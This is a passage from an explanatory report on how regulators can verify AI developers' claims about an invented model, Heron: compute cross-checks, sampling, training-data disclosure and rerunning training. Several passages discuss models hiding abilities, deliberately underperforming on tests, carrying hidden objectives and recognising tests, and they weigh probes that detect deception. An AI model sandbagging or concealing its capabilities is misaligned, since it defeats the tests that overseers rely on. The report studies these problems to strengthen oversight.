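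| Result | Heron scored 34 per cent | The original answers, re-marked, and a similar score on a rerun | Answers that earn a different score | Transcripts and marking code, plus the model for a rerun |
| Standing practice | A filter screens every request | A filter log that matches a separate log of all requests | One request that reached Heron unscreened | Both logs and the live settings |
| Absence | Heron does not hide its abilities | No method available today is enough | One clear case of hiding | The weights and internal computations, as well as test results |

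The 50 per cent threshold is easy to look up in the developer's Framework. The checker should also find out when the developer set it, since a developer could raise a threshold after seeing a bad score. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* of the Code of Practice helps by requiring a dated changelog for every update to the Framework.

"We consider the risk acceptable" is a judgement, so a checker cannot use logs to prove it false. The checker can still find out whether the developer applied its own criteria and whether the facts behind the judgement are true.

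The sentence "We found no sign that Heron hides its abilities" needs the most care. Read literally, it only reports the result of a search, so it would be true even if the developer had barely looked. Many readers will take it to mean that Heron doesn't hide its abilities, which is a much stronger claim. The checker should list both claims.

It is also safer to finish the list before looking at any evidence. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026), which describes software for checking the work of AI agents, uses this order so that evidence cannot change what is evaluated. Otherwise, a checker who finds a gap in the filter's logs may be tempted to read "every request" as "nearly every request" and pass the claim.

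Checking claims one by one can miss problems, because true claims can add up to a misleading document. For example, the outside team may have tested Heron without the web access that customers get. Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction errors" for wrong conclusions that people reach by treating one part as enough to judge the whole. So the checker has to ask at the end whether the confirmed claims, taken together, support the developer's conclusion.

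### Making a claim precise enough to check

Even after splitting, "a filter screens every request" is too vague. "Every" may or may not include requests from the developer's own staff, and the developer may have replaced the filter twice since writing the sentence. Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, list four things to fix before anyone can check a claim of this sort:

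- the policy and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
- the records that would settle it, and who writes them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

A testable version might read: "From 1 to 30 September, version 3 of the filter scored every customer request before Heron received it." The checker would compare the filter's log with the log of the gateway, the software through which all customer requests enter. Any request in the gateway's log without an earlier entry in the filter's log would refute the claim. This claim is narrower than the original, so the checker should report that it omits staff use and all months except September.

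Zhao and colleagues work through an invented case in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. They narrow the claim to emails with attachments sent in March, then compare the agent's log with the logs of the mail gateway and the server that issues approvals. One email has a confirmation in the agent's chat window but no approval in the server's complete log, which is enough to contradict the claim for the whole month. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for the relevant hour, so they call the claim "undecidable" for that email and do not accuse the firm of a violation. They have not yet tested the method on real or deliberately falsified records.

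The case also shows why a claim about "every" action is easier to refute than to support. One authenticated exception refutes it, but supporting it requires evidence that the records captured every action and that each one complied.

Undecidable verdicts will probably be common. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) reports that developers often regard documentation as time-consuming and optional, so a missing record may only mean that nobody kept one. A checker should still report the gap and name the record that would have settled the question. Software may not do this reliably. Human auditors who reviewed AI agents' audit work for *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) found that some agents relied on the client's own documents where they needed third-party evidence, and some tended not to leave items open. Anyone using AI to check hundreds of claims in a Model Report should watch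 for both errors.

### Which errors matter

Accountants call an error material if it could change the decision of someone relying on the document. For a Model Report, that person is usually a regulator deciding whether to investigate, demand a safeguard or restrict a model.

If Heron's true training compute is 2.6×10^25 FLOP, the developer has made an error of about 8 per cent, but it has no regulatory consequence because Heron is still above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. If the true figure is 1.1×10^26, Heron counts as a frontier model in California and its developer must publish a transparency report. The checker therefore needs only enough evidence to rule out a figure about four times higher than the one reported. A reported figure of 9.5×10^25 would need a much closer check.

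The same applies to the score of 34 per cent. An error of three points probably changes nothing, but an error of sixteen would put Heron in the next risk tier. The Code requires a safety margin below the tier, so a smaller error could also matter if it used up that margin.

Financial auditors decide in advance how much error they can tolerate. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, a US auditing standard on sampling, defines this as the largest error one account could contain without making the financial statements materially wrong when combined with errors elsewhere. If an auditor checks 50 of 1,000 items and finds overstatements of $3,000, they project $60,000 for the whole account and compare this with the tolerable amount. A checker can't add up the errors in a Model Report this way, because a wrong score and a missing filter have no common unit. Instead, they have to trace each claim to the conclusion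 it supports.

The checker can start with the Model Report's own list of conditions that would undo the case for accepting the risk. A claim is clearly material if one of those conditions would already have occurred if the claim were false. But the signatory writes the list, so the checker should also look for conditions missing from it.

The EU and California treat small errors differently. The California Legislature's text of SB 53 bans only "materially" false or misleading statements. The AI Act has no such limit for answers to a request for information, but Article 101 in the European Commission's consolidated text makes seriousness a factor in the size of the fine.

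Intent can also make a small error important. The PCAOB's standard notes that fraud ordinarily calls for a broader rethink than a mistake does. If someone at the developer deliberately changed a score from 36 to 34, the checker would have reason to doubt every other score, even though the two-point difference itself hardly matters.

### How many claims to check

A full technical file may contain hundreds or thousands of claims, too many to check individually, so reviewers usually check a random sample.

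Let p be the share of claims that are false. A claim drawn at random is true with probability 1 − p. If the file is large, each draw hardly affects the next, so the chance that all n draws are true is (1 − p)^n. The chance of finding at least one false claim is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^n

If 5 per cent of claims are false, a checker who tests 59 claims has a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false one, because the chance of finding none is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. If 1 per cent are false, the checker needs to test 299. As a rule of thumb, the number of checks needed for a 95 per cent chance is 3 divided by the proportion of claims that are false.

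If 5 per cent or more of the claims in the file were false, the checker would probably have found one in a sample of 59, though a clean sample doesn't prove that every claim is true. The same formula can be applied to the five random samples per evaluation in a Model Report. If the developer had wrongly marked 5 per cent of the model's answers, five samples would include at least one of those answers only 23 per cent of the time, so the AI Office has good reason to ask for more samples.

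These figures overstate how likely the checker is to find a false claim, because they assume that a meaningful share of the claims are false and that every check detects a false claim when there is one. A developer who wants to mislead a regulator may need only one false claim. If a file has 400 claims and only the one about the filter is false, 59 random checks have a 15 per cent chance of including it. The checker would need to check 380 claims to have a 95 per cent chance.

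False claims are also unlikely to be spread evenly through the file. A developer has little reason to lie about Heron's release date, which anyone can look up, and more reason to lie about a dangerous test result. A random draw would give each claim the same chance of selection, wherever the false ones were. But checkers short of time tend to pick claims they can settle quickly, and a dishonest developer would put the false ones among those that take longer to check. Even when the checker draws a false claim, the evidence may not expose it. If a check detects a false claim only half the time, the checker needs 119 checks instead of 59 in a file where 5 per cent of claims are false.

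To deal with this, the PCAOB tells financial auditors to examine individually any item for which they cannot justify the risk of missing an error, and to sample from the rest. For Heron, this would mean checking the compute, the score, the outside test and the filter in full, and drawing a random sample of the routine claims.

### Accuracy and completeness

Sampling the claims in a file cannot reveal what the developer left out. The PCAOB's standard likewise says that an auditor cannot detect items missing from a company's accounts by sampling the recorded ones. To look for unrecorded sales, it suggests starting with shipping documents, since a company that hides a sale may still have the paperwork for the shipment.

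To test accuracy, the checker starts with a claim in the Model Report and looks for the record behind it. Testing completeness works in the other direction. The checker starts with records made for another purpose, such as the list of jobs run on the developer's computers or invoices from outside testers, and looks for each item in the Model Report. If the developer reported only eight of eleven evaluations, the checker could find the other three in the job list, provided they could recognize evaluations among thousands of other jobs.

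The records must also come from someone other than the person whose work is being checked. Developers sometimes offer tamper-evident logs as proof. Each entry in such a log contains a fingerprint of the one before, so later edits show up, but the log can't reveal an event that nobody recorded. Zhao and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the records of software that runs AI agents. A tamper-evident log that the software kept about itself revealed none of them, while a log kept outside the software revealed all 28.

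People can also reveal omissions. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The criticism is fair, because such information arrives by chance. But for finding omissions, a tip from an employee who ran an unreported test may be more useful than 299 random checks. SB 53 protects employees who report violations to the attorney general, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal channel.

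### Claims that something is absent

Claims that a model lacks some property remain difficult to test even with complete records and honest staff. Seth and Sankarapu conclude that behavioural tests, which look only at what a model does, cannot verify that it has no hidden objective or tendency to deceive, because a model can hide a property during testing. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues prove that if the same logs are compatible with a claim being true and with its being false, a sound rule for checking the claim must return "undecidable".

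The dispute is largely about how well models can hide things from testers, which depends partly on whether they recognize tests. Suppose a checker initially puts the chance that Heron has a hidden objective at 10 per cent. If a model with such an objective would pass all the tests one time in five, a clean result lowers the chance to about 2 per cent. If it would pass every time, the chance stays at 10 per cent, however many tests the checker runs.

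Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access needed to verify a law's claims and the access independent checkers can get. They rated 21 laws, guidelines and other governance instruments by colour. Green means checkers can routinely verify the claims, amber means they could partly verify them under special access arrangements, and red means they currently lack the necessary access.

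| Rating | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 3 | SB 53; the vetoed SB 1047; EU rules for high-risk AI systems |
| Amber | 16 | Article 55 of the EU AI Act; the Code of Practice |
| Green and amber | 1 | Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit with a governance questionnaire |
| Not rated | 1 | A UN General Assembly resolution |

The ratings are weaker evidence than the argument. Seth and Sankarapu checked only four of the 21 against the original legal text, and many of the 21 are voluntary guidelines. They also record behavioural tests and documents as the evidence for both Article 55 and SB 53, but rate Article 55 amber and SB 53 red. They rate SB 53 red because they think it requires claims such as the absence of hidden objectives. But a developer could comply with the statute's duty to summarize its risk assessments by reporting honestly that its tests could not settle whether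 such claims are true.

This supports the most obvious reply to Seth and Sankarapu, that regulators need to keep risk within bounds but don't need proof that it is absent. Aviation regulators approve aircraft without proof that they will never crash. The Code similarly uses measurable risk tiers and a safety margin in case tests fail to bring out a model's full abilities. Seth and Sankarapu answer that engineers understand how aircraft fail and that physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody has comparable limits for frontier models.

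Their answer is convincing for hidden objectives. The Code's approach also depends on at least one absence claim, because signatories must define a tier that the model has not reached. A ten-point margin protects against ordinary measurement error, but it would not help if Heron could score 80 per cent and deliberately scored 34. If a model is not deliberately underperforming, a well-designed test with a margin can still give a regulator a bound it can act on without being certain.

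Seth and Sankarapu concede that behavioural tests can show that a model has a capability, and are often adequate for narrower claims about bias, robustness and specific limits on capability. They also acknowledge that many of the laws deliberately ask for a sound process because absolute verification is impossible. Their position on capability is not entirely consistent, since they elsewhere list "bounded catastrophic capability" among the things behavioural tests cannot establish. The strongest version of their argument covers only properties that a model might conceal.

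For those properties, Seth and Sankarapu propose a voluntary trial in which checkers also examine a model's internal computations. They cite probes that caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of honest ones. But Goyal and colleagues' probes did far worse on unfamiliar kinds of lies, and Seth and Sankarapu say such methods are not yet mature enough to close the gap. If the trial fails, they want governments to ask developers to support narrower claims.

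A checker can begin narrowing claims now. For example, the developer could replace "we found no sign that Heron hides its abilities" with "Heron's scores on 400 tasks changed by less than two points when we told it that a high score would delay its release". An outsider with the transcripts and the model could check the second claim. That check would still leave open whether Heron hides its abilities in ways that the 400 tasks did not reveal.

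## Checking what the documents say about training

Claims about how a developer trained a model are easier to check than claims about what might be hidden in the model. Training a frontier model occupies thousands of chips for weeks and uses as much electricity as a small town, and other companies keep records of some of this chip and electricity use. The training data is harder to check because usually only the developer has it.

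### Calculating the compute in two ways

The developer of Heron, the invented model from the previous section, reported 2.4×10^25 FLOP. Suppose its technical documentation adds that Heron has 200 billion parameters and trained on 20 trillion tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. For each token, it takes about two operations per parameter to produce a prediction and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. The total is therefore about six times the parameters times the tokens:

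6 × (2×10^11) × (2×10^13) = 2.4×10^25 FLOP

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, recommend comparing this figure with an estimate from the hardware. Suppose the developer used 20,000 chips for 40 days, or 3,456,000 seconds. Each chip can in theory perform 10^15 operations per second, but chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so training achieves only part of that speed. This part is the utilisation, and Heron's was 35 per cent:

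20,000 × 10^15 × 0.35 × 3,456,000 ≈ 2.4×10^25 FLOP

Energy use gives a third figure. If each chip draws 1.4 kW, including its share of the servers and cooling, 20,000 chips draw 28 MW. Over 960 hours that comes to about 27 GWh, which the checker can compare with the documented energy figure and the data centre's electricity bills.

The agreement between these estimates is only as good as the records behind them.

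| Input | Heron's figure | Developer's own record | Independent evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 200 billion | Model configuration file | A count of the weights, if the checker has them |
| Tokens | 20 trillion | Data manifest and run logs | Almost none |
| Chips | 20,000 | Logs of the software that assigns jobs to chips | Bills from a cloud company or chip seller |
| Peak speed | 10^15 operations per second | Training code, which shows the number format | Manufacturer's data sheet |
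| Utilisation | 35 per cent | Run logs | A short test on the same type of chip |
| Duration | 40 days | Dates on logs and checkpoints | Cloud and electricity bills |
| Energy | 27 GWh | Data-centre meters | Electricity supplier's bills |

Two of these inputs, the parameter count and the chip's peak speed, can easily mislead a checker. Many models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those active parameters belong in the formula. If Heron had a trillion parameters and used 200 billion for each token, a checker who counted all of them would get 1.2×10^26 FLOP and wrongly conclude that Heron had passed California's threshold. The peak speed depends on how precisely the chip stores numbers. Erben and colleagues note that chips typically run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones.

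Utilisation is the easiest input to adjust, because it normally lies between 20 and 60 per cent. For 20,000 chips over 40 days, that range gives 1.4×10^25 to 4.1×10^25 FLOP, which is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's 10^26. To get Heron below the EU's threshold, the developer would have to claim a utilisation of about 14 per cent, which would be suspiciously low. Even at 100 per cent, the chips could have performed only 6.9×10^25 operations, too few to reach California's threshold. With 8-bit numbers they could have reached it, but only at a utilisation above 72 per cent. A checker who has confirmed the number of chips, the dates and the number format can therefore tell which laws apply to this run without knowing the utilisation exactly.

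### How large a gap is suspicious

Honest estimates rarely match exactly. Erben and colleagues report that the two methods differ by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models, and by at most a factor of two. The simple formula is often much closer than that. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent below a detailed calculation that accounts for the length of the training texts.

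The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) allows developers to produce their figure by either method, provided that they document their assumptions and believe the result to be accurate within 30 per cent. This margin matters most near the threshold. A developer that reports 8×10^24 FLOP may have used 1.04×10^25 and still be within the margin, so the AI Office has reason to look closely at any figure from about 7.7×10^24 upwards.

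Erben and colleagues would treat a more than tenfold gap between the two methods as evidence of non-compliance. That threshold is too lenient for deciding when to ask questions, because an error of less than fivefold would be enough to hide that Heron falls under California's law. It would be more sensible to ask the developer to explain any gap larger than twofold, and to treat a gap larger than tenfold as evidence of non-compliance only if the developer can't explain it.

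A dishonest developer can also make its false figures agree with one another. Suppose Heron's developer reported 8 trillion tokens and 16 days of training. The formula would give 9.6×10^24 FLOP and the hardware 9.7×10^24, both just under the EU threshold. The developer could lower its energy figure to 11 GWh to match. Erben and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a developer's figures with one another cannot detect this kind of fraud.

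Most developers rent at least some of their chips from cloud companies such as Amazon and Microsoft, which record usage to bill for it. A bill for 20,000 chips over 40 days, for example, would expose a false claim about training. The records show the most computation a customer could have done, and the way the chips were connected can indicate whether the customer was training a large model. But a developer can split its training among several cloud companies, and some developers belong to the same company as their cloud supplier. About 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe, which makes it difficult for EU authorities to compel their owners to provide records. Erben and colleagues suggest encouraging developers to obtain the records themselves and submit them as proof. A checker should then ask the cloud company to send the records directly, because a developer could alter them.

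A checker can also estimate training compute from the model's test scores, because models trained with more compute predict text better in a fairly regular way. This method needs no confidential information. But developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute, so it is probably useful only for spotting a model that performs far better than its reported compute would suggest.

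### Computation that the formula leaves out

The cross-check works well for pretraining. It is more difficult for later stages, partly because the EU counts only some of their compute. The European Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, and its annex gives examples.

| Activity | Counts under the EU guidelines? | Included in 6 × parameters × tokens? |
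|---|---|---|
| Pretraining and fine-tuning | Yes | Yes, if the token count covers both |
| Reinforcement learning | Not named, but the general rule covers it | Only in part |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | No |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers | No | No |
| Training a larger model from which this one learns | No | No |
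| Experiments that fail and whose results are discarded | No | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No | No |

Synthetic data is text that an AI model writes for use in training. If Heron's developer had a 200-billion-parameter model write 10 trillion tokens and kept only the best trillion, the writing alone would have taken about 2 × (2×10^11) × 10^13 = 4×10^24 operations. The EU counts all of these operations, including those for the nine trillion discarded tokens. They would add 17 per cent to Heron's total, but the formula leaves them out because it counts only the tokens that Heron trained on.

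Reinforcement learning has the same problem. In this stage, the model attempts tasks, and the developer's software adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. A model may write thousands of words for each attempt, and the developer may discard most attempts. Erben and colleagues say this stage took a significant share of the compute for the Chinese company DeepSeek's reasoning model, but that other developers have published too little for outsiders to know how much compute they use for it. A checker needs separate logs for this stage, showing how many tokens the model wrote as well as how many it trained on.

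The hardware estimate, by contrast, can be too high because it includes everything that ran on the chips, even work the EU excludes. The usual monitoring tools can't separate two programs sharing a chip. Erben and colleagues therefore advised against excluding specific techniques, although they recommended leaving out the generation of reusable synthetic data. The exclusions give developers a legitimate explanation for almost any gap between the electricity bill and the reported figure. If a developer says that failed experiments account for 10 GWh, the checker should ask for the logs of those experiments and compare their dates with the meter readings.

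The exclusion for distillation (learning from a larger model) could let a developer lawfully stay below the threshold. The developer could train a very large model, use its answers to train a smaller one, and count only the compute used to generate the answers and train the smaller model. The larger model would have its own documentation if the developer sold it in the EU. If the developer kept it in-house, the AI Office might learn of the model only from the chips and electricity it used.

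Even a correct figure for training compute is a weaker guide to capability than it used to be. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) points out that developers can improve a model's answers by letting it reason for longer or make many attempts. In Ansari's example, a capability that would need 10^26 operations of training if the model answered in one go would need perhaps only 10^24 if the model could use more computation on each answer. A regulator that has verified Heron's training compute therefore still needs to assess its capabilities.

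### Finding training runs that nobody declared

A developer might avoid documenting a training run by not declaring it. Its documents would contain no false claims, so a checker has to start with the chips and account for how they were used.

This first requires knowing who has enough chips. Erben and colleagues suggest several ways to find out, including requiring cloud companies to identify their largest customers, requiring chip sellers to disclose large orders, and looking for data centres in satellite images. A US executive order, since revoked, required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second. At 10^15 operations per second per chip, that threshold is 100,000 chips. The cluster that trained Heron was a fifth of that size, so it would not have had to be reported.

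For a known data centre, the next step is compute accounting. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes this as adding up the computation a company has declared and comparing the total with physical measurements, such as the chips' power draw. An undeclared run could show up as chips using more power than the declared work needs, declared work taking suspiciously long, or a pattern of power use that doesn't fit the declared type of work.

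Suppose Heron's developer runs its 20,000 chips at full power for 90 days, which uses about 60 GWh. It declares 27 GWh for training Heron and 20 GWh for answering customers. The remaining 13 GWh would run the whole cluster for 19 days. At Heron's utilisation, that is about 1.2×10^25 FLOP, enough to train another model above the EU threshold. The developer may have an innocent explanation, such as experiments or inefficient software, but it should be able to show the logs. Brundage and colleagues say auditors should see compute allocation, which is how a company divides its chips among projects. These records would show which team used the remaining 13 GWh.

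The method becomes less precise as companies get bigger. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at 35 per cent utilisation performs about 1.1×10^27 operations a year, so an accounting error of 1 per cent could hide a run of 1.1×10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold. Hourly readings would reveal a run that used the whole cluster for four days, but they would help much less if the developer spread the run across the year.

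Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle expose both false declarations and undeclared runs.

| Layer | How it could expose an undeclared run | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record what they run and sign the record | People have repeatedly broken such features |
| Network taps | Devices copy some of the data passing between chips and compare it with declared work | The best versions require redesigned hardware |
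| Power and other sensors | Measured use exceeds declared use | Nobody can yet predict precisely what honest work should use |
| Whistleblower programmes | An employee reports the run | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Staff interviews | Accounts contradict one another | Depends on how well people lie |
| Intelligence agencies | Agents or intercepted messages reveal the run | Hard for anyone else to confirm |

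The three layers that rely on people are the closest to ready. Baker and colleagues expect that developers could get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Keeping error margins small might require a sensor for each chip, and Nvidia alone was expected to sell 1.5 to 2 million H100 chips in 2024. Installing fewer sensors, such as one per server rack, would be cheaper but less precise.

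Baker and colleagues studied a harder problem than the AI Office faces. They asked how rival states could check an arms-control agreement when the other side might manufacture the chips, control the data centre and suppress witnesses. A company in a dispute with a regulator, by contrast, has outside suppliers, employees who can resign, and bills issued by others. The Commission can start by requesting existing meter readings under Article 91 and comparing them with the supplier's figures, without installing anything. However, it has no express power to interview staff about a model.

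Baker and colleagues also suggest letting employees confidentially read what their employer has told the regulator, which would take few resources. Employees usually don't know what those claims are, so they can't recognise a false one. If the engineers who trained Heron could read the compute and data claims, any of them could report that the run lasted 40 days instead of 16.

### What developers must disclose about data

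The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template for the public summary of training data. The Commission wanted the summary to help people such as authors exercise their rights, but not to reveal how a developer combines its data, so the template asks for little that an outsider could test.

| Question | Public summary | Technical documentation | What an inspector with the files could do |
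|---|---|---|---|
| How much text? | One of three ranges: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more | Number of data points | Count the tokens and compare the total with run logs |
| Which websites? | The top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content | Type and origin of the data | Search for any domain |
| Which licensed collections? | Only whether there are any, and whether they contain text, images or other media | Type and origin of the data | Match contracts with files |
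| Which public datasets? | Names of large ones; a general description of the rest | Type and origin of the data | Compare the files with the published versions |
| Was a particular book used? | No answer | No answer | Search for its text |

Heron's 20 trillion tokens would fall into the same range as 200 trillion. Under the rule on websites, a developer that scraped 50 million domains would list only 5 million. Smaller companies may list only 5 per cent of their domains or 1,000, whichever is lower. The owner of a small website would therefore usually learn nothing from its absence from the list. The Commission recommends, but does not require, that developers answer questions about unlisted domains.

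The AI Office may check whether a provider has filled in the template correctly, but it will not check whether the provider used particular works. Authors who suspect that a provider used their books for training therefore have to pursue the matter in court.

Providers were slow at first to publish the required summaries of their training content. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that a search in January 2026, before enforcement began, found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. According to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026), the formal requests on copyright and transparency sent in August were aimed particularly at providers that had not published summaries or taken part in voluntary talks.

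Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries from other organizations, along with a similar document for Microsoft's Phi-4 model. They scored each against up to 242 criteria. The summary for the Swiss model Apertus scored highest, with 93 per cent for transparency and 97 per cent for usefulness. Phi-4's document scored 33 and 25 per cent, although Microsoft had not labelled it as the required summary. In that document, Microsoft answered a question about whether it had used public data by saying that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

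These scores measure how well a provider filled in the form, not whether its answers are true. Blankvoort and colleagues couldn't check the answers against the data because they had only the documents. Their method can also favour providers that have less to disclose. The company Bria AI scored well partly because it declared only licensed data, about which the template asks very little, and it would have received the same score if that declaration were false. Still, the AI Office can use incomplete forms to decide quickly whom to question first.

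### Testing the data itself

An inspector with access to the data should start with the data manifest. The developer can compute a hash of each file and one hash of the whole manifest. If the developer gives the manifest's hash to the AI Office when training starts, it cannot later replace a file without detection. The inspector can then choose files at random, recompute their hashes, and read the files to see whether they match the documentation.

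Random sampling is a poor way to find small undeclared sources. By the rule of thumb from the previous section, an inspector would need to open about 30,000 files to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a file from a source that supplied 0.01 per cent of the collection. A computer search of the entire collection for certain domains, titles or passages would be easier, and the developer could run it on its own machines under supervision.

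The hashes fix the contents of the manifest, but they do not show that it is complete. The compute check helps a little, because it limits how many tokens the developer could have used. If Heron had trained on 30 trillion tokens instead of 20 trillion, the same chips would have needed about 60 days. But replacing a trillion tokens of web pages with as many tokens of pirated books would leave the compute unchanged, and adding the books while keeping the web pages would increase it by only 5 per cent, well within the margin of error.

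Membership tests use the model itself to check whether a passage was in its training data. A model usually assigns slightly higher probability to text it was trained on than to other text, so a tester compares the passage's probability with those of similar passages that can't have been in the training data. Membership is hard to detect because some passages are easy to predict anyway, and a large model may be trained on each text only once among trillions of tokens.

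Results for single documents have been poor. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan et al., 2024) tried several tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters and found that most barely did better than guessing. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes et al., 2025) used a more powerful method that needs much more computation because it involves training many comparison models. In realistic conditions, this method still scored below 0.7, where 0.5 is guessing.

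Even when a test has a low false positive rate, most of the documents it flags can be false positives. For example, a test might detect 10 per cent of the documents a model trained on and wrongly flag 1 per cent of the others. If an inspector used it to check 10,000 documents, 500 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag 50 and wrongly flag 95. About two thirds of its flags would be wrong.

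Testing many texts from one source together is more reliable than testing one, because small differences add up. The inspector needs comparison texts of the same kind that the model has definitely not seen, and these are hard to find. Articles published after training finished may differ because they mention newer events. If the model reproduces a long passage word for word, that is much stronger evidence that it trained on the text, though a model that reproduces nothing may still have trained on it.

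These tests are therefore better for deciding where to look than for proving what a developer used. An inspector who can search the files needs them only to look for signs that the files are incomplete.

### What copyright lawsuits revealed

Lawsuits in the United States have shown how much a published description can omit. Anthropic's description of the training data for its Claude 3 models listed public information from the internet, data from third parties and contractors, and data the company had generated itself. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a case brought by authors, the evidence showed that the company had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and had bought and scanned millions of printed books. Judge William Alsup set out these facts in an order in June 2025.

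Meta wrote in its Llama 3 paper that the training text came from "a variety of data sources". In *Kadrey v. Meta*, internal messages showed employees discussing the use of LibGen, a large pirate library, and the company's downloads from such libraries became part of the case.

The published descriptions were so vague that they could omit the pirated books without being false, and a reader could not have inferred from them that there were any to look for. Compute checks would not have helped either, because seven million books, at roughly 100,000 tokens each, contain 700 billion tokens, only 3.5 per cent of the data for a model like Heron.

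The emails and download records were useful because they showed where files came from and who had approved them, which the text of a book doesn't show. They also covered files that a company had kept but might never have used for training. A training manifest would omit any unused files, so an inspector who wants to know how a developer obtained its data should also ask for the download records.

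Court-ordered inspectors can lose their work when it is stored on the developer's computers. In the *New York Times*'s case against OpenAI, the newspaper's experts searched the training data on machines that OpenAI provided. The newspaper's lawyers told the court in November 2024 that the search had taken more than 150 hours when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased results from one of the machines. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders. Inspectors should keep an independent copy of their search results, even if the training data can't leave the developer's computers.

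### Rerunning parts of the training

If a developer keeps enough records, a checker can repeat part of the training and see whether it produces the same weights. Jia and colleagues proposed this in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), originally so that developers could prove that they had done the work of training a model. Shavit adapted the idea for regulation in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). It has four steps:

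1. During training, the developer saves the settings, the exact order of the data and a checkpoint at regular intervals.
2. The checker chooses some of the intervals.
3. For each one, the checker loads the first checkpoint and trains it on the data that the developer says came next.
4. The checker compares the resulting weights with the developer's next checkpoint. They should be almost identical, apart from small differences in how chips round numbers.

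If Heron's developer had saved a checkpoint every hour, there would be about 960 intervals. Storing only the weights, at two bytes per parameter, would take 400 GB for each checkpoint and about 384 TB in all. Repeating 1 per cent of the training would take 2.4×10^23 FLOP, which would keep 200 chips busy for 40 days. A government could afford this, but it would take longer than most investigations allow unless the checker could borrow a larger cluster.

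Checking 1 per cent of the intervals also leaves a lot of data unchecked. Heron trained on about 21 billion tokens in an average hour, or roughly 200,000 books' worth. If the developer had used undeclared books during a single hour, a checker who chose ten intervals at random would have about a 1 per cent chance of choosing that hour.

More seriously, researchers have found ways to fake the records. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022) reviews several. The simplest is to join the records of two training runs. This leaves a sudden jump in the weights, which the checker can find by examining the largest changes first. A cleverer method is to train honestly for a short time and then construct artificial data that moves the weights almost directly to those of a finished model. This jump looks like the result of genuine training on that data.

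Jia and colleagues counted a fake training history as a successful attack only if it took less computation than honest training. That standard makes sense when the aim is to prevent people from claiming work they have not done, but a method that meets it could still fail to protect a regulator. A developer that wants to conceal its use of pirated books has already trained its model, and it might be willing to spend extra money on a fake history that shows only lawful data.

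*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this more directly with proof-of-training-data, in which the developer has to convince the checker that particular data produced the final weights. One of its two safeguards is that the developer commits, before training, to a random seed, the number from which the software generates its random choices. This prevents the developer from trying many starting points afterwards until one fits a false account of the training.

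The second safeguard relies on a model's tendency to temporarily fit recent training data too closely. A checkpoint saved just after the model trained on a batch of text should predict that text unusually well compared with earlier and later checkpoints. The checker can test whether the data in the developer's record shows this pattern. This is also a membership test, but the saved checkpoints provide much more evidence than the finished model alone.

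In experiments, Choi and colleagues caught all the attacks on proof-of-learning known at the time. Attacks designed to evade their tests might still succeed, and in 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed detecting code and data designed to fake a rerun as an unsolved research problem. For now, a successful rerun is good evidence against careless errors and clumsy fraud, but relying on it would be risky with a well-resourced developer that had planned the deception before training began.

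### Chips that certify what they ran

Chips could instead create the evidence while they work. In attested training, a chip signs a certificate recording which code and data it used and which weights resulted. The signature depends on a secret key inside the chip that the developer can't read, so the developer can't forge a certificate later. The certificate would contain hashes, so a checker could match it to a data manifest without taking the data away.

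Baker and colleagues report that developers of security software released a limited version of such certificates in 2023, and that Nvidia, Google and others have built or announced chips with some of the necessary features. One such feature is secure boot, which allows a chip to start only with approved software. If the approved software always records what it runs, a developer could not simply leave out an embarrassing run. That would make the certificates useful for finding omissions, where most of the other methods in this section are weak.

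The hardware is not yet secure enough for that. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in the relevant security technologies of Intel and its competitor AMD. Software updates can fix some flaws, but others are built into the chip. Replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

A certificate also describes data by its hash, which does not reveal what a file contains. A developer could disguise pirated books before training on them, and the certificate would still be genuine, so an inspector would have to open some of the files. In any case, Heron's developer could not obtain a certificate now, because the chips would have had to sign it during training.

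## Checking reported test results

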